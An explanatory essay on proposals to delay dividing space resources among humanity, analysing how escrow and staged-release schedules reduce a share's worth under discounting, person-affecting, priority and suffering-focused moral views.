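# Value systems that lose out when allocation of future resources is deferred

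## Deferring the division of future resources: what is proposed and why

Nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies beyond Earth, and nobody owns it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space, but leaves many questions open about who may use the resources there. Some moral philosophers and AI researchers propose that humanity delay dividing most of these resources. A trustee would hold them, or release them in portions over centuries or longer, while people work out what the resources should be used for.

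Waiting is much worse by some moral outlooks than by others. Someone who thinks a happy life counts the same whenever it happens loses very little if the settlers leave a thousand years later, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today could lose nearly everything, because those people may be dead by the time the resources arrive. Writers on the subject have mostly asked whether waiting is good for humanity as a whole, and have seldom asked who loses by it.

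### The resources and the claims on them

The nearest resources are in the solar system. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and the asteroids and other planets hold far more metal and rock than anyone could mine on Earth. Beyond that are the stars of the Milky Way, and then other galaxies. The expansion of the universe limits what can be reached, because galaxies past a certain distance recede too fast for any ship to catch, even one travelling at almost the speed of light. The reachable region contains roughly 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. Split evenly among eight billion people, that is two and a half Milky Ways each. In *Space governance*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours accordingly thinks that almost all of humanity's future could lie beyond Earth, but it doubts that anyone yet knows a reliable way to improve that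 future.

A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, addresses what anyone would do with two and a half galaxies. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times the negentropy of one (roughly, the capacity to do useful work, which runs down with use). Bigger mansions soon stop making anyone happier, but the available years of life and computing power for one's own thinking grow almost in step with resources. Whether that matters depends on the moral view. On a linear view, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, so the thousandth galaxy counts as much as the first. On a satiable view, a limited amount is enough to meet nearly every aim, so most of the galaxies add little value.

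A value system, or view for short, is a set of moral beliefs about what resources should be used for. Saying that a view has a claim to a share of the resources means that somebody is entitled to that share and will spend it on the view's aims. The holder might be a trustee, an AI system acting on instructions, or the view's adherents, each with a personal holding. The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses personal holdings. Commenters in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* describe its epilogue as giving everyone a ticket worth, in expectation, about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or two Milky Ways. If one ticket-holder in twenty were a committed utilitarian, utilitarianism would in effect have a claim to 5% of the resources.

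### Now, later, or in portions

The simplest arrangement is to divide everything at once and let each claimant start using a share. In an escrow, a trustee holds the resources unused until a set date or until some condition is met, then hands them over. Staged release splits the resources into portions called tranches, each with its own release date. The release schedule lists the dates and the fraction released on each.

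Suppose, for illustration, that a view has a 5% claim. If division happens now, its adherents receive 5% today. Under a ten-thousand-year escrow, they receive nothing until the end, when they get the full 5%. Under ten equal tranches, they receive 0.5% today and another 0.5% at each later date. The claim is 5% in every case, but the delay loss varies. Delay loss is the fraction of the share's worth, by the holder's own moral standard, that disappears because release comes late.

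Proposals tend not to distinguish between delaying the release of resources and delaying the decision about who gets them. In the first case, a trustee fixes everybody's percentage now and releases the resources later. In the second, some future process decides who gets each portion, so a view has only a chance of getting a later portion, not a claim to one. A view whose adherents are dying out then has reason to worry that it will get none of the later portions, as well as about when they will be released.

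### Why wait, and for how long

The case for waiting rests on two premises. The first is that early choices about space may be impossible to undo. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the usual version of this worry. Advanced AI could compress a century of economic growth into a decade, bringing space settlement much sooner than anyone planned for, and whoever got there first would control vast resources and could lock in the values of that moment. The second premise is that those values are probably wrong in some respect. Most past societies accepted practices that now look monstrous, such as slavery, and it would be a strange coincidence if the last of these mistakes had just been corrected. Dividing the galaxies now therefore risks making a present moral mistake permanent and very large. Waiting, by contrast, would forfeit few resources.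 The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that cosmic expansion carries about one part in five billion of the reachable resources out of range each year, or 0.02% over a million years.

Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill are the best-known advocates of a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Ord writes of centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, in its 2019 research agenda, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on the difficulty of philosophy, spoke the same year of thousands or millions. MacAskill raised a million as a possibility in a 2018 podcast interview. These figures are rough indications of scale that differ by a factor of several thousand, and nobody derived them from a model of how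 moral inquiry proceeds. Ord doesn't ask for a complete answer first, only for enough confidence about the broad shape of a good future before each irreversible step, which already points towards allocating some resources sooner than others.

All those figures date from before it was plausible that AI might do much of the reflecting. In *AI 2040*, superintelligent systems arrive in 2040 and, as Scott Alexander summarises the plot in *Introducing Plan A*, solve whichever philosophical problems are solvable, then advise human governments on settling the stars. If that is right, a million years' worth of argument might fit into a few years, but this is far from certain. In the forum discussion, a member of the *AI 2040* team agrees that making AI systems competent at philosophy may be very hard and won't happen by default. The speed of reflection still matters for who loses, because moral progress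 depends on how much good thinking gets done, while someone with forty years to live is affected by how many calendar years it takes.

A harder doubt is whether people would use the time to reflect, which a release date alone does not guarantee. One commenter in the same discussion expects that as soon as believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful to a creed, someone will, and that others will follow to prove their loyalty. After a thousand-year wait, people would then hold much the same opinions as before. Another commenter replies that it would be surprising if dogmatic settlers kept the same version of their dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, and probably for more than a few hundred. Past religions support this reply, since they have constantly split and drifted. But none of them had software that could correct each believer every day, so their history is weaker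 evidence than it looks.

Even a modest division requires answering some moral questions first. *AI 2040* lets people do more or less as they like with their holdings, subject to rules against slavery and torture. Its supplement on space governance, as quoted by a commenter, says that finding the precise bounds of such rules may take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). One open problem it lists is what exactly counts as a negative experience. If someone is given a galaxy before that problem is solved, torture might go on there under another description.

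### The proposals on the table

MacAskill's version is the least specific and has no schedule. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he listed delaying decisions around space governance among the ways to keep humanity's options open, along with preventing autocracy and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary. Delaying the decisions has to mean delaying large-scale settlement too, because settlers would otherwise make the decisions by occupying territory. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the ability to grab unowned resources within the solar system as the first reason why space governance could matter. MacAskill also wants work on improving the decisions when they are eventually made.

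Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It describes a future they recommend rather than predict, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The division of space appears only in the epilogue and in the supplement, which the project classifies as speculative analysis. Alexander, who did some of the writing, says the team feared that discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue*, the supplement tentatively proposes releasing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

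The phrase "and so on" leaves the dates of the later tranches open. If there are ten tranches in all and one follows every thousand years after the third, the last tenth is released 8,000 years from now. If instead each wait is ten times as long as the one before, the fourth tranche comes at ten thousand years, the fifth at a hundred thousand, and the last at ten billion. By then, at Ord's rate, most of what is now within reach would be gone unless the trustee had already collected it. Both schedules are illustrations that fit the three dates the critic reports. The choice between them makes no difference to anyone concerned with the next few centuries, because 20% arrives within a hundred years either way. For a patient linear view, it largely determines whether the loss from delay is trivial or serious.

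The critic's alternative is to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick, to some future competition or civic process. The motive is inequality, not moral uncertainty. In the epilogue, people may sell their tickets for assets on Earth, and the critic expects today's rich to end up with most of the galaxies. Later rounds would give everyone else another chance. This proposal defers the decision about who gets the resources, whereas a plain escrow defers only their release.

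Releasing resources by distance also makes far less available at the start than releasing them by time. The first shell, which extends 1,000 light-years, contains perhaps ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. The first time-based tranche, a tenth of everything within reach, would be about two billion Milky Ways, or a quarter of a galaxy per person. On these rough numbers, that tranche is about twenty trillion times larger than the first shell. The shell does include the whole solar system, and it may be plenty for people who want medicine, comfort and a long life. Later rounds would be very uneven. The Milky Way runs out within the first hundred shells, and apart from some small satellite galaxies, there is then little to allocate until the Andromeda galaxy, at around the 2,500th shell.

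Basing the delay on distance has one advantage. Nobody can reach the second shell in less than a thousand years, so its eventual owner might lose nothing if it is assigned a few centuries from now, provided that ships are allowed to leave before anyone knows who will own them.

A reader of the post objected that open rounds would lead people to copy themselves, or raise large numbers of loyal offspring, to win a bigger share in the next round. The critic would count all copies of a person as one claimant and adjust for the advantage of those who have used early resources to augment themselves. Mistakes in one round can also be fixed in the next, which isn't true of a single final division. Another problem, which the critic credits to the supplement, is that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets the future, they will spend the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly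 improves itself) competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Every unassigned shell gives them something more to compete over, which seems a good reason to fix the shares early, even where release comes late.

### Whether anyone could hold the resources back

Holding future resources in escrow works only if nobody can seize them before they are divided. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes why ordinary policing is poorly suited to such large distances. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years. Punishment after the fact would be almost useless, so enforcement would have to travel with the ships, as the title suggests, or stop them from leaving.

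Human agreements have a poor record over periods much shorter than a thousand years. Alexander, discussing the proposed deal on AI between the United States and China, notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely two years. *AI 2040* avoids this problem by having trusted AI systems take over the most basic functions of government around 2040, before the division of space begins. A thousand-year escrow probably does need a similar arrangement. *On Owning Galaxies* is more sceptical, and calls it a failure of imagination to suppose that present property rights will survive superintelligence and turn into title to galaxies. If that is right, claims are worthless whether they are made early or late.

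Politics is currently moving away from deferral. Smith's *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation asserting American aspirations to settle the solar system and beyond. Some people who want happy lives to be created early also fear that a wait, once begun, would never end.

### The views most exposed to delay

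Views that prioritize present suffering and present people, including many person-affecting views (on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone), stand to lose because the people they are about may die before the resources reach them. On views with a pure time preference, which give well-being less weight merely because it comes later, a share of the resources loses value with each year of waiting, at the view's discount rate. On views that favor creating happy lives early, waiting means losing the lives that a prompt release would have made possible in the meantime, even if just as many people live later.

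## How a release schedule changes what a share is worth to each view

How much each of these views loses depends on the release dates, and anyone can calculate it for simple cases. Two views with equal claims eventually receive the same number of galaxies, but those galaxies may be worth far more to one than to the other.

Schemes for dividing resources among moral views usually measure each view's share by the amount of resources it receives. A paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies well-being, considers splitting a donor's resources among the moral theories the donor finds credible, then spending each part as its theory recommends. Equal sums are a reasonable measure of equal shares when the money is available now, but equal numbers of galaxies are not when the galaxies arrive on different dates.

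### Worth and delay loss

The worth of a share to a view is the sum, over all tranches, of the amount released times the weight the view gives to that date:

W = a₁w(t₁) + a₂w(t₂) + … + aₙw(tₙ)

Here a₁ is the amount in the first tranche, t₁ is the number of years until its release, and w(t₁) is the weight on that date, with today's weight equal to 1. British officials do a similar calculation when they appraise a road or a hospital, multiplying each year's costs and benefits by that year's discount factor under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*.

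Let W₀ be the worth of the same share if the trustee released all of it today. Then:

delay loss = 1 − W / W₀

A view that keeps 23% of the worth therefore has a delay loss of 77%.

W and W₀ come from the same view, so the calculation doesn't require weighing one morality against another, which nobody has a good way of doing. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a scale on which human extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. A common-sense utopia, roughly today's society with plenty for everyone and without its worst flaws, confined to the solar system, might score 0.8 on a view that limits how good things can get and 0.0001 on a view with no limit. Averaging those scores assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on both views. MacAskill calls that assumption arbitrary, and defining the scale by other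 outcomes can change which option comes out best.

Expressing a view's delay loss as a percentage of its own W₀ avoids the problem, because multiplying the view's scale by a constant changes W and W₀ in the same proportion. Adding a constant to the scale makes no difference either, provided that worth means the improvement over never getting the share. The drawback is that these percentages can't be used to compare absolute losses between views. If one view loses 90% and another 50%, it doesn't follow that the first has lost more, or that anyone has treated it unfairly.

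### Ten tranches or one release

The table shows how much of a share's worth five linear views would keep under a tranche schedule and under an escrow. The tranche schedule is the slower of the two that fit the *AI 2040* proposal, with ten equal tranches in years 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on up to ten billion. The escrow releases the whole share in year 1,000.

| Linear view | Ten tranches, year 0 to year 10 billion | Single release in year 1,000 |
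|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 100% | 100% |
| Discounts at 0.1% a year | 23% | 37% |
| Discounts at 0.5% a year | 16% | 0.7% |
| Discounts at 1% a year | 14% | 0.005% |
| Counts only people alive today | 10% | 0% |

These illustrative figures assume that every release happens as promised, that a galaxy is equally useful whenever it arrives, that no galaxies drift out of reach in the meantime, and that everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years.

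For the view that discounts at 0.1%, the first tranche counts in full, the second at 90% and the third at 37%. The fourth, in year 10,000, counts at less than a hundredth of one percent. The ten tranches together are worth about as much as 2.27 tranches today, so this view keeps 23% of the claim's full value. The seven tranches from year 10,000 onwards make up 70% of the claim but contribute less than a thousandth of a percentage point to that 23%. The faster schedule, which ends after 8,000 years, would raise the figure only to 25%.

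For the view that discounts at 1% a year, a share released in stages is worth nearly three thousand times as much as one released all at once after a long wait. For the view that discounts at 0.1%, the single release is worth more, because the staged schedule delivers most of the share so late that it has almost no value even at that lower rate. The two schedules are worth the same at a discount rate of about 0.16% a year.

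Experts recommend rates both above and below that figure. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes a survey in which the most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but disagree on why*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on the subject. Only 14 gave a figure for pure time preference, and their median was 0.075%. At that rate a linear view would keep 24% under the ten tranches and 47% under the single release.

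The experts were thinking about public policy, though, and applying their figures across millennia is hard to justify. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend keeping pure time preference at 0.5%, but they propose no standard discount rate beyond about 125 years. For longer projects, they want officials to analyse welfare effects explicitly.

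Governments use higher overall rates, but putting one into the worth formula would be a mistake. The 3.5% that the Treasury applied when Freeman and Groom reported has three parts: 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% because people will probably be richer later and so gain less from an extra pound, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Only the 0.5% is a weight on dates. The 2% doesn't apply to a linear view, which has no such diminishing returns. The risk of catastrophe matters to every view, however patient. If an escrow had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, a release in year 1,000 would lose 63% of its expected worth even for a holder with no time preference.

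Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends giving priority to people who are nearer in time, but points out that under a constant rate, saving one person today eventually outranks saving a billion people who live far enough ahead. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the weight should level off somewhere above zero. The argument is about duties to save lives, but the same kind of curve can be used in the worth formula. Suppose a view discounts at 1% a year until the weight falls to 5%, and the weight then stays at 5%. Under the ten tranches, the view keeps 18% instead of 14%. Under the single release it keeps 5%, about a thousand times as much as under a constant rate. The worth of a share therefore depends heavily on how a view weighs dates many centuries away, and surveys that ask for a single rate provide very little information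 about that.

### Views that need only a little

All five views in the table are linear. For a satiable view, the first tranche may do nearly all the good that the whole share could. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the cosmos, contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children or enjoying the weekend, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. According to the essay, 1% of the cosmos is 99% as good as all of it for the mundane values, while the exotic values require 99% of the cosmos to reach the same level.

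Suppose that a view with a 5% claim counts only people alive today. Its first tranche is 0.5% of everything within reach, or about 100 million Milky Ways. Under the ten-tranche schedule, the view loses 90% of its share's value if it is linear, but almost nothing if one well-run solar system would meet its aims. For a view with such limited aims, each amount in the formula must be replaced by the progress that tranche makes towards those aims, given what has already arrived.

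Being satiable helps a view only if some resources arrive in time. Under the single release in year 1,000, the satiable version loses everything, as the linear one does.

Some views that seem satiable may be linear in practice. Some put a limit on the goodness of the universe as a whole, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. If it does, MacAskill argues, humanity's contribution would be so small compared with the total that each extra galaxy would add almost the same amount of value.

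Other views limit the good that humanity can add but count good and bad things separately. MacAskill estimates that, on these views, using one part in 10²² of the resources for bad things, about one star system's worth, could be enough to rule out a mostly great future. Such a view gains little from getting its own tranche early, because so much depends on what other claimants do with theirs, a factor the worth formula leaves out.

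Many people probably have a mixture of satiable and linear aims. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people who are already very rich may value further resources linearly, and not necessarily for altruistic reasons. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Suppose half of what a person values is satiable, and the other half is linear and discounted at 1%. Under the ten tranches, that person keeps nearly all of the first half and 14% of the second, or about 57% overall.

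### Whether growth makes up for waiting

If the held resources grow at a yearly rate g while the view discounts at a rate r, a tranche released in year t keeps ((1 + g)/(1 + r))ᵗ of its worth. When g equals r, waiting doesn't change the tranche's worth. When g is higher, a holder who received everything today would choose to save it anyway. When g is lower, the tranche loses worth each year at roughly the difference between the two rates. A view that discounts at 1% while its holdings grow at 0.9% is therefore in nearly the same position as one that discounts at 0.1% with no growth. Under the single release, it keeps 37% of the worth, compared with 0.005% if its holdings didn't grow.

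Freeman and Groom rely on the same equivalence for health spending, which the Treasury discounted at 1.5% rather than 3.5%. They recommend using the ordinary rate and letting the value placed on health rise over time. They find that the answer hardly changes if that value rises by 2% a year.

Growth on this scale can't last, however. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy extrapolates from present energy use of 18 terawatts at 2.3% a year, close to the historical trend. Energy use would pass the Sun's output in about 1,300 years and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that, although light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* similarly concludes that the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain the economy's present growth rate for another 10,000 years. Slower growth only postpones the limit. To keep pace with a 1% discount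 rate, the holdings would have to grow about 21,000-fold by year 1,000 and more than 10⁴³-fold by year 10,000.

Escrow makes this harder still, since a fixed share of all reachable matter doesn't grow while it sits unused. People may get more use out of each star over time, but efficiency also has limits. Murphy gives the example of LED lamps, which are already within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. For a view that discounts at 0.1%, a 2.7-fold improvement by year 1,000 is enough to offset the discounting, which seems quite possible if technology is still immature when the escrow begins. But if AI brought technology close to its limits within a few decades, most of the improvement would happen before the second tranche was released.

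No rate of growth helps a view that gives later dates no weight at all, because any amount times zero is zero.

### Resources of the wrong kind

The analysis so far has treated all parts of a tranche as interchangeable, but the purposes a resource can serve depend on where it is. A distant galaxy cannot help anyone on Earth this century, even if the trustee releases it today. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and anything it sent back would take as long again. Nothing more than forty light-years away can be reached and brought back within an eighty-year lifetime. The worth formula should therefore use the date on which a resource can first serve the view's aims, which may be much later than its release date.

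For a view that counts only people alive today, nearly all of W₀ then comes from the solar system, so the contents of the first tranche matter more than its size. Suppose again that the view is linear and that a tenth of its share arrives at once. If that tenth is an even sample of the whole share, the view gets a tenth of its part of the solar system and loses 90%, as in the table. If the tenth includes all of that part, the view loses almost nothing. If the tenth consists entirely of remote galaxies, the view loses everything.

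With a constant discount rate, travel time reduces W and W₀ in the same proportion, so the table's percentages still hold if every tranche is an even sample. But almost all the worth comes from nearby stars. At 1% a year, a resource 1,000 light-years away has at most 0.005% of the weight of one usable today.

*Stratified Utopia* treats it as a happy coincidence that values that need nearby resources also tend to be satiable and concerned with the near future, while those that can use distant galaxies tend to be linear and patient. The pattern has exceptions. Forethought notes that some groups might value the solar system for its own sake, and people with religious attachments to Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges have satiable values but can be as patient as any utilitarian. They may not mind when most of their share arrives, but no number of galaxies would make up for losing that place.

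## Views that put present suffering and present people first

Three moral views give strong reasons to help someone who is in severe pain today, and people often confuse them. A priority view puts people who are badly off now ahead of everyone else. A present-people view is a person-affecting view limited to people who already exist, and it counts the healthy and rich as well as the sick and poor. A suffering-focused view makes reducing suffering the main goal, and on the version considered here, a day of agony counts the same whenever it happens. All three favor treating the person in pain now, but they differ in how much value they give to treatment that can only come in a hundred years.

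A view can limit concern to present people without being biased against later dates. Bostrom (2003) explains in *Astronomical Waste* that different policies lead to different people being born, because large decisions change which sperm fertilises which egg. Almost nobody born eighty years into an escrow would have existed if the trustee had released everything at the start. The escrow hasn't made those people better or worse off, so a present-people view ignores them when choosing between the two policies.

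A priority view is harder to pin down, because "now" is ambiguous. Suppose a trustee reads the instruction "help those who are badly off now" in year 100. If "now" means the day of release, only the beneficiaries have changed, and the view may have lost little. But "now" could also mean when the escrow began, and the people who were badly off then may all be dead. The discussion below uses this second meaning.

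### A patient who dies before the release

Suppose a hundred-year escrow holds a share of resources that could have paid for a patient's cure in the first year. The patient lives in pain for 30 years and then dies of the disease.

On the priority view, each of those years of pain is a loss, because the share could have prevented it. The present-people view also counts the loss of the healthy years the patient would have had after year 30. Both losses become final when the patient dies. When the trustee pays out 70 years later, a share ten times or a million times as large would do no more for this patient. Bostrom allows that on some theories later events might affect the well-being of the dead, but he expects any such effect to be small or zero.

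On a suffering-focused view, the 30 years of pain are also bad. But if the share relieves 30 years of equally bad pain in somebody else after year 100, and nobody would otherwise have relieved that pain, the total amount of suffering is the same as if the trustee had paid immediately.

Some suffering-focused views don't add up totals like this. Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, describe a principle that Ohlsson proposed in 1979. It forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if this means that someone else dies or suffers unbearably. Withholding a cure so that later settlers can make better use of their galaxies seems very much like what the principle forbids, and if so it would be wrong however good the galaxies turned out to be.

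### If present people live until the release

Life extension could change the result for the patient. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligent AI would be best for existing people, given that it might kill everyone or cure ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more.

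Those two figures correspond to yearly death rates of one in 40 and one in 1,400. The table applies these rates to an escrow, assuming that a release is worth more to a present-people view when more present people are alive to receive it. The results are illustrative and do not come from Bostrom.

| When life extension arrives | Present people alive in year 100 | Present people alive in year 1,000 |
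|---|---|---|
| Never | 8% | 0% |
| Year 20 | 57% | 30% |
| At once | 93% | 49% |

The 8% is too high, because real death rates rise steeply with age and very few people now alive would reach year 100 without new medicine. In the other rows, a steady risk of death works like a discount rate. With life extension from the start, a linear present-people view keeps 49% of the value of its share under a thousand-year escrow, somewhat more than a view that discounts at 0.1% a year would keep.

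If life extension arrives in year 20 and also cures the disease, the patient who would have died in year 30 is probably alive and well when the resources are released. Deferral then does this patient very little harm on the present-people view, but on the priority view the 20 years without relief are a loss that nobody can undo. By year 100 there may also be nobody left to help on the priority view, since the people who were badly off at the start are either dead or cured.

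This kind of medicine depends on knowledge and hardly at all on owning other galaxies. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives before anyone divides up space, so an escrow that covered only distant resources wouldn't have to delay any treatment. Present people would lose far more if the escrow also held back the technology.

Present people might still want the galaxies for the extra years of life and thinking power that the resources could provide. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that if the benefit of these never tails off, even a 1% chance that present people live to use the resources has enormous expected value for them. On this linear view, a long wait for distant galaxies puts most of the share's value at risk, whereas on a satiable view almost nothing is lost by waiting once everyone has good medicine.

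### How long existing people would choose to wait

Bostrom's 2026 model starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. If remaining life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, launching raises life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

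The fuller version allows for delay, during which safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Expected years of life, if the launch comes after t years, are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the years a person expects to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk.

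The best waits are mostly short. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch at once when the starting risk is 5%, wait eight months when it is 20%, and wait a little over nine years when it is 50%. The longest finite wait in this version is 58 years, for a starting risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year.

These results are biased towards haste because the model's death rate is much too high for the near future. One death a year for every 40 people would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. If the death rate before launch is 1% a year, the same formula lengthens the wait from eight months to between eight and nine years, which is still far short of a century.

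A long reflection benefits existing people less than Bostrom's delay does. In Bostrom's model, waiting lowers the chance that everyone now alive will be killed. Reflection about how to use distant galaxies mainly improves what later people do with them. Someone with a present-people view ignores that benefit, and would therefore accept only a short escrow on anything that present people need.

Better medicine would lower the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year postponement would carry less risk of death than a ten-year one does at current rates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers cases where the death rate drops to one in 1,400 before the launch. The longest pause in those cases is 43 years, partly because the calculations discount later years of life by at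 least 1.5%.

Existing people don't all have the same interest in speed. The old and the sick may not survive a delay that a healthy 20-year-old would barely notice, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from a gamble, so giving extra weight to the worse off shortens the best delay. On an opposing view, a life is more or less complete at about 70, so extra centuries add little and what matters is preventing early death among the young. Bostrom suspects that this idea comes from how unpleasant old age is now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but little evidence about whether anyone would value a thousand more years at the same rate.

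If the people who control the timing are never very old or very sick, it may always suit them to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group is in charge with its own reasons for delay. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, but he worries about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. An escrow's trustee could easily be either, so a fixed release date protects present people better than a condition that somebody must judge.

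The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but neglects much of what they want. Many people care about future generations, and few would accept a large risk of extinction for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges these preferences but leaves them out of the calculation. The objection also matters for escrow if a present-people view counts the satisfaction of people's wishes. Waiting may then serve a grandmother who wants her descendants to settle space wisely, even though she will never see the result, but it doesn't help a patient whose strongest wish is to be free of pain.

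### Whether the far future crowds out the present poor

Present people can also lose out because the future contains so many others. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, the philosopher Hupfer directs this complaint at longtermism, the view that concern for the long-term future is a moral imperative. Anyone who ranks causes by the figures she takes from MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves will never fund malaria nets. By those figures, a $100 donation saves about 0.025 lives if spent on nets, but yields around 300,000 additional lives if spent on deflecting asteroids, 200 million if spent on preparing for pandemics, and a trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover.

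Hupfer accepts that a single such choice may harm nobody. But if wealthy donors repeatedly choose this way, resources shift away from people in poor countries. She compares this to a law that doesn't mention a minority group but leaves it much worse off after a decade. Longtermists could adopt a rule against causing serious harm in the near term, but Hupfer thinks this wouldn't work. An absolute rule would undermine longtermism, and if the rule had an exception for high enough stakes, the exception would always apply, because trillions of future lives are always at stake.

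One reply is that relieving present suffering would take only a tiny fraction of all available resources. On Bostrom's low estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, an average star could support ten billion biological humans, more than are alive today, and the Virgo Supercluster (the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way) has about ten trillion stars. Setting aside one star to support everyone now living would reduce the supercluster's value on a linear view by one part in ten trillion.

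This reply is convincing about galaxies, but it doesn't answer Hupfer's objection, which is about money that people have now. This year's budgets are small enough that nets and asteroid defence compete for funding, and resources released in a hundred years can't pay for nets today. The reply is more useful as an argument about the escrow itself. If helping present people leaves almost as much for patient goals, people who hold patient views have little reason to oppose releasing that help immediately.

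A fixed claim gives some protection against crowding out. A 5% share reserved for present people stays at 5%, however many future lives somebody else could create with those resources. But the protection does not help them if the trustee distributes the resources after they have died.

### Why suffering-focused views may welcome a wait

On many suffering-focused views, unused galaxies are no loss. Knutsson and Vinding describe empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful" and deny that adding happy beings would improve it. Some value is given to happiness in what they call weak negative versions of utilitarianism, so late settlement is some loss on those views, but reducing suffering generally comes first.

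These views may even gain from deferral, because settling space could multiply suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives a personal estimate of about 70% that colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside any compromise between suffering reducers and others. Settlers might spread wild animals to new planets, run simulations whose inhabitants feel pain, or build computer systems whose components suffer. They could also rescue suffering creatures on other worlds, but nobody has found any, and Tomasik doubts that people would pay for the missions. Tomasik remains uncertain whether settlement would be good or bad on balance.

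Postponing this harm achieves almost nothing if suffering counts the same whenever it happens. If settlers who leave in year 1,000 run the same simulations that settlers leaving today would have run, the escrow has changed only the date of the suffering. On a suffering-focused view, waiting helps only if it prevents settlement or makes the settlers more careful.

Optimists expect later people to take more care, because they will know more and can still decide not to spread. Several writers sympathetic to suffering-focused ethics find this argument weak. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects their reasons, most of which they gave in discussions of human extinction. Lukas Gloor points out that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course end up in control, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz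 similarly argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option well.

The same reasoning applies to a long escrow, since a civilisation disciplined enough to keep one for a thousand years is probably not the most dangerous kind. Anthony DiGiovanni gives a better reason to wait. If settlers leave before people have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate later on reducing suffering. A reader who commented on the post is less hopeful about reflection, suggesting that even after careful thought, many people might still accept a huge risk of suffering for huge amounts of happiness, or insist on harsh retribution.

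### Suffering during the wait and after it

Farmed and wild animals may go on suffering while the trustee holds the resources. Whether this outweighs the benefits of waiting depends heavily on which animals count. Farmers keep roughly 20 billion chickens at any time, which comes to 20 trillion chicken-years over a thousand-year escrow. On Bostrom's low estimate, the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans. If one in ten billion of them were miserable, they would endure 20 trillion years of misery every two years. Making settlement even slightly more humane would then easily justify the wait.

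But wild insects outnumber chickens by hundreds of millions to one. If insects suffer, and if their suffering counts as much as a human's, a thousand years of it on Earth would equal about a billion years of misery in that settled supercluster. These figures are illustrative, and few people would weigh an insect equally with a human. The comparison also holds only if the settlers take no insects with them. Even so, only suffering that the held resources could have ended counts against the escrow. Closing factory farms requires changes in law, diet and food technology on Earth, and nobody yet knows how to help wild insects on a large scale.

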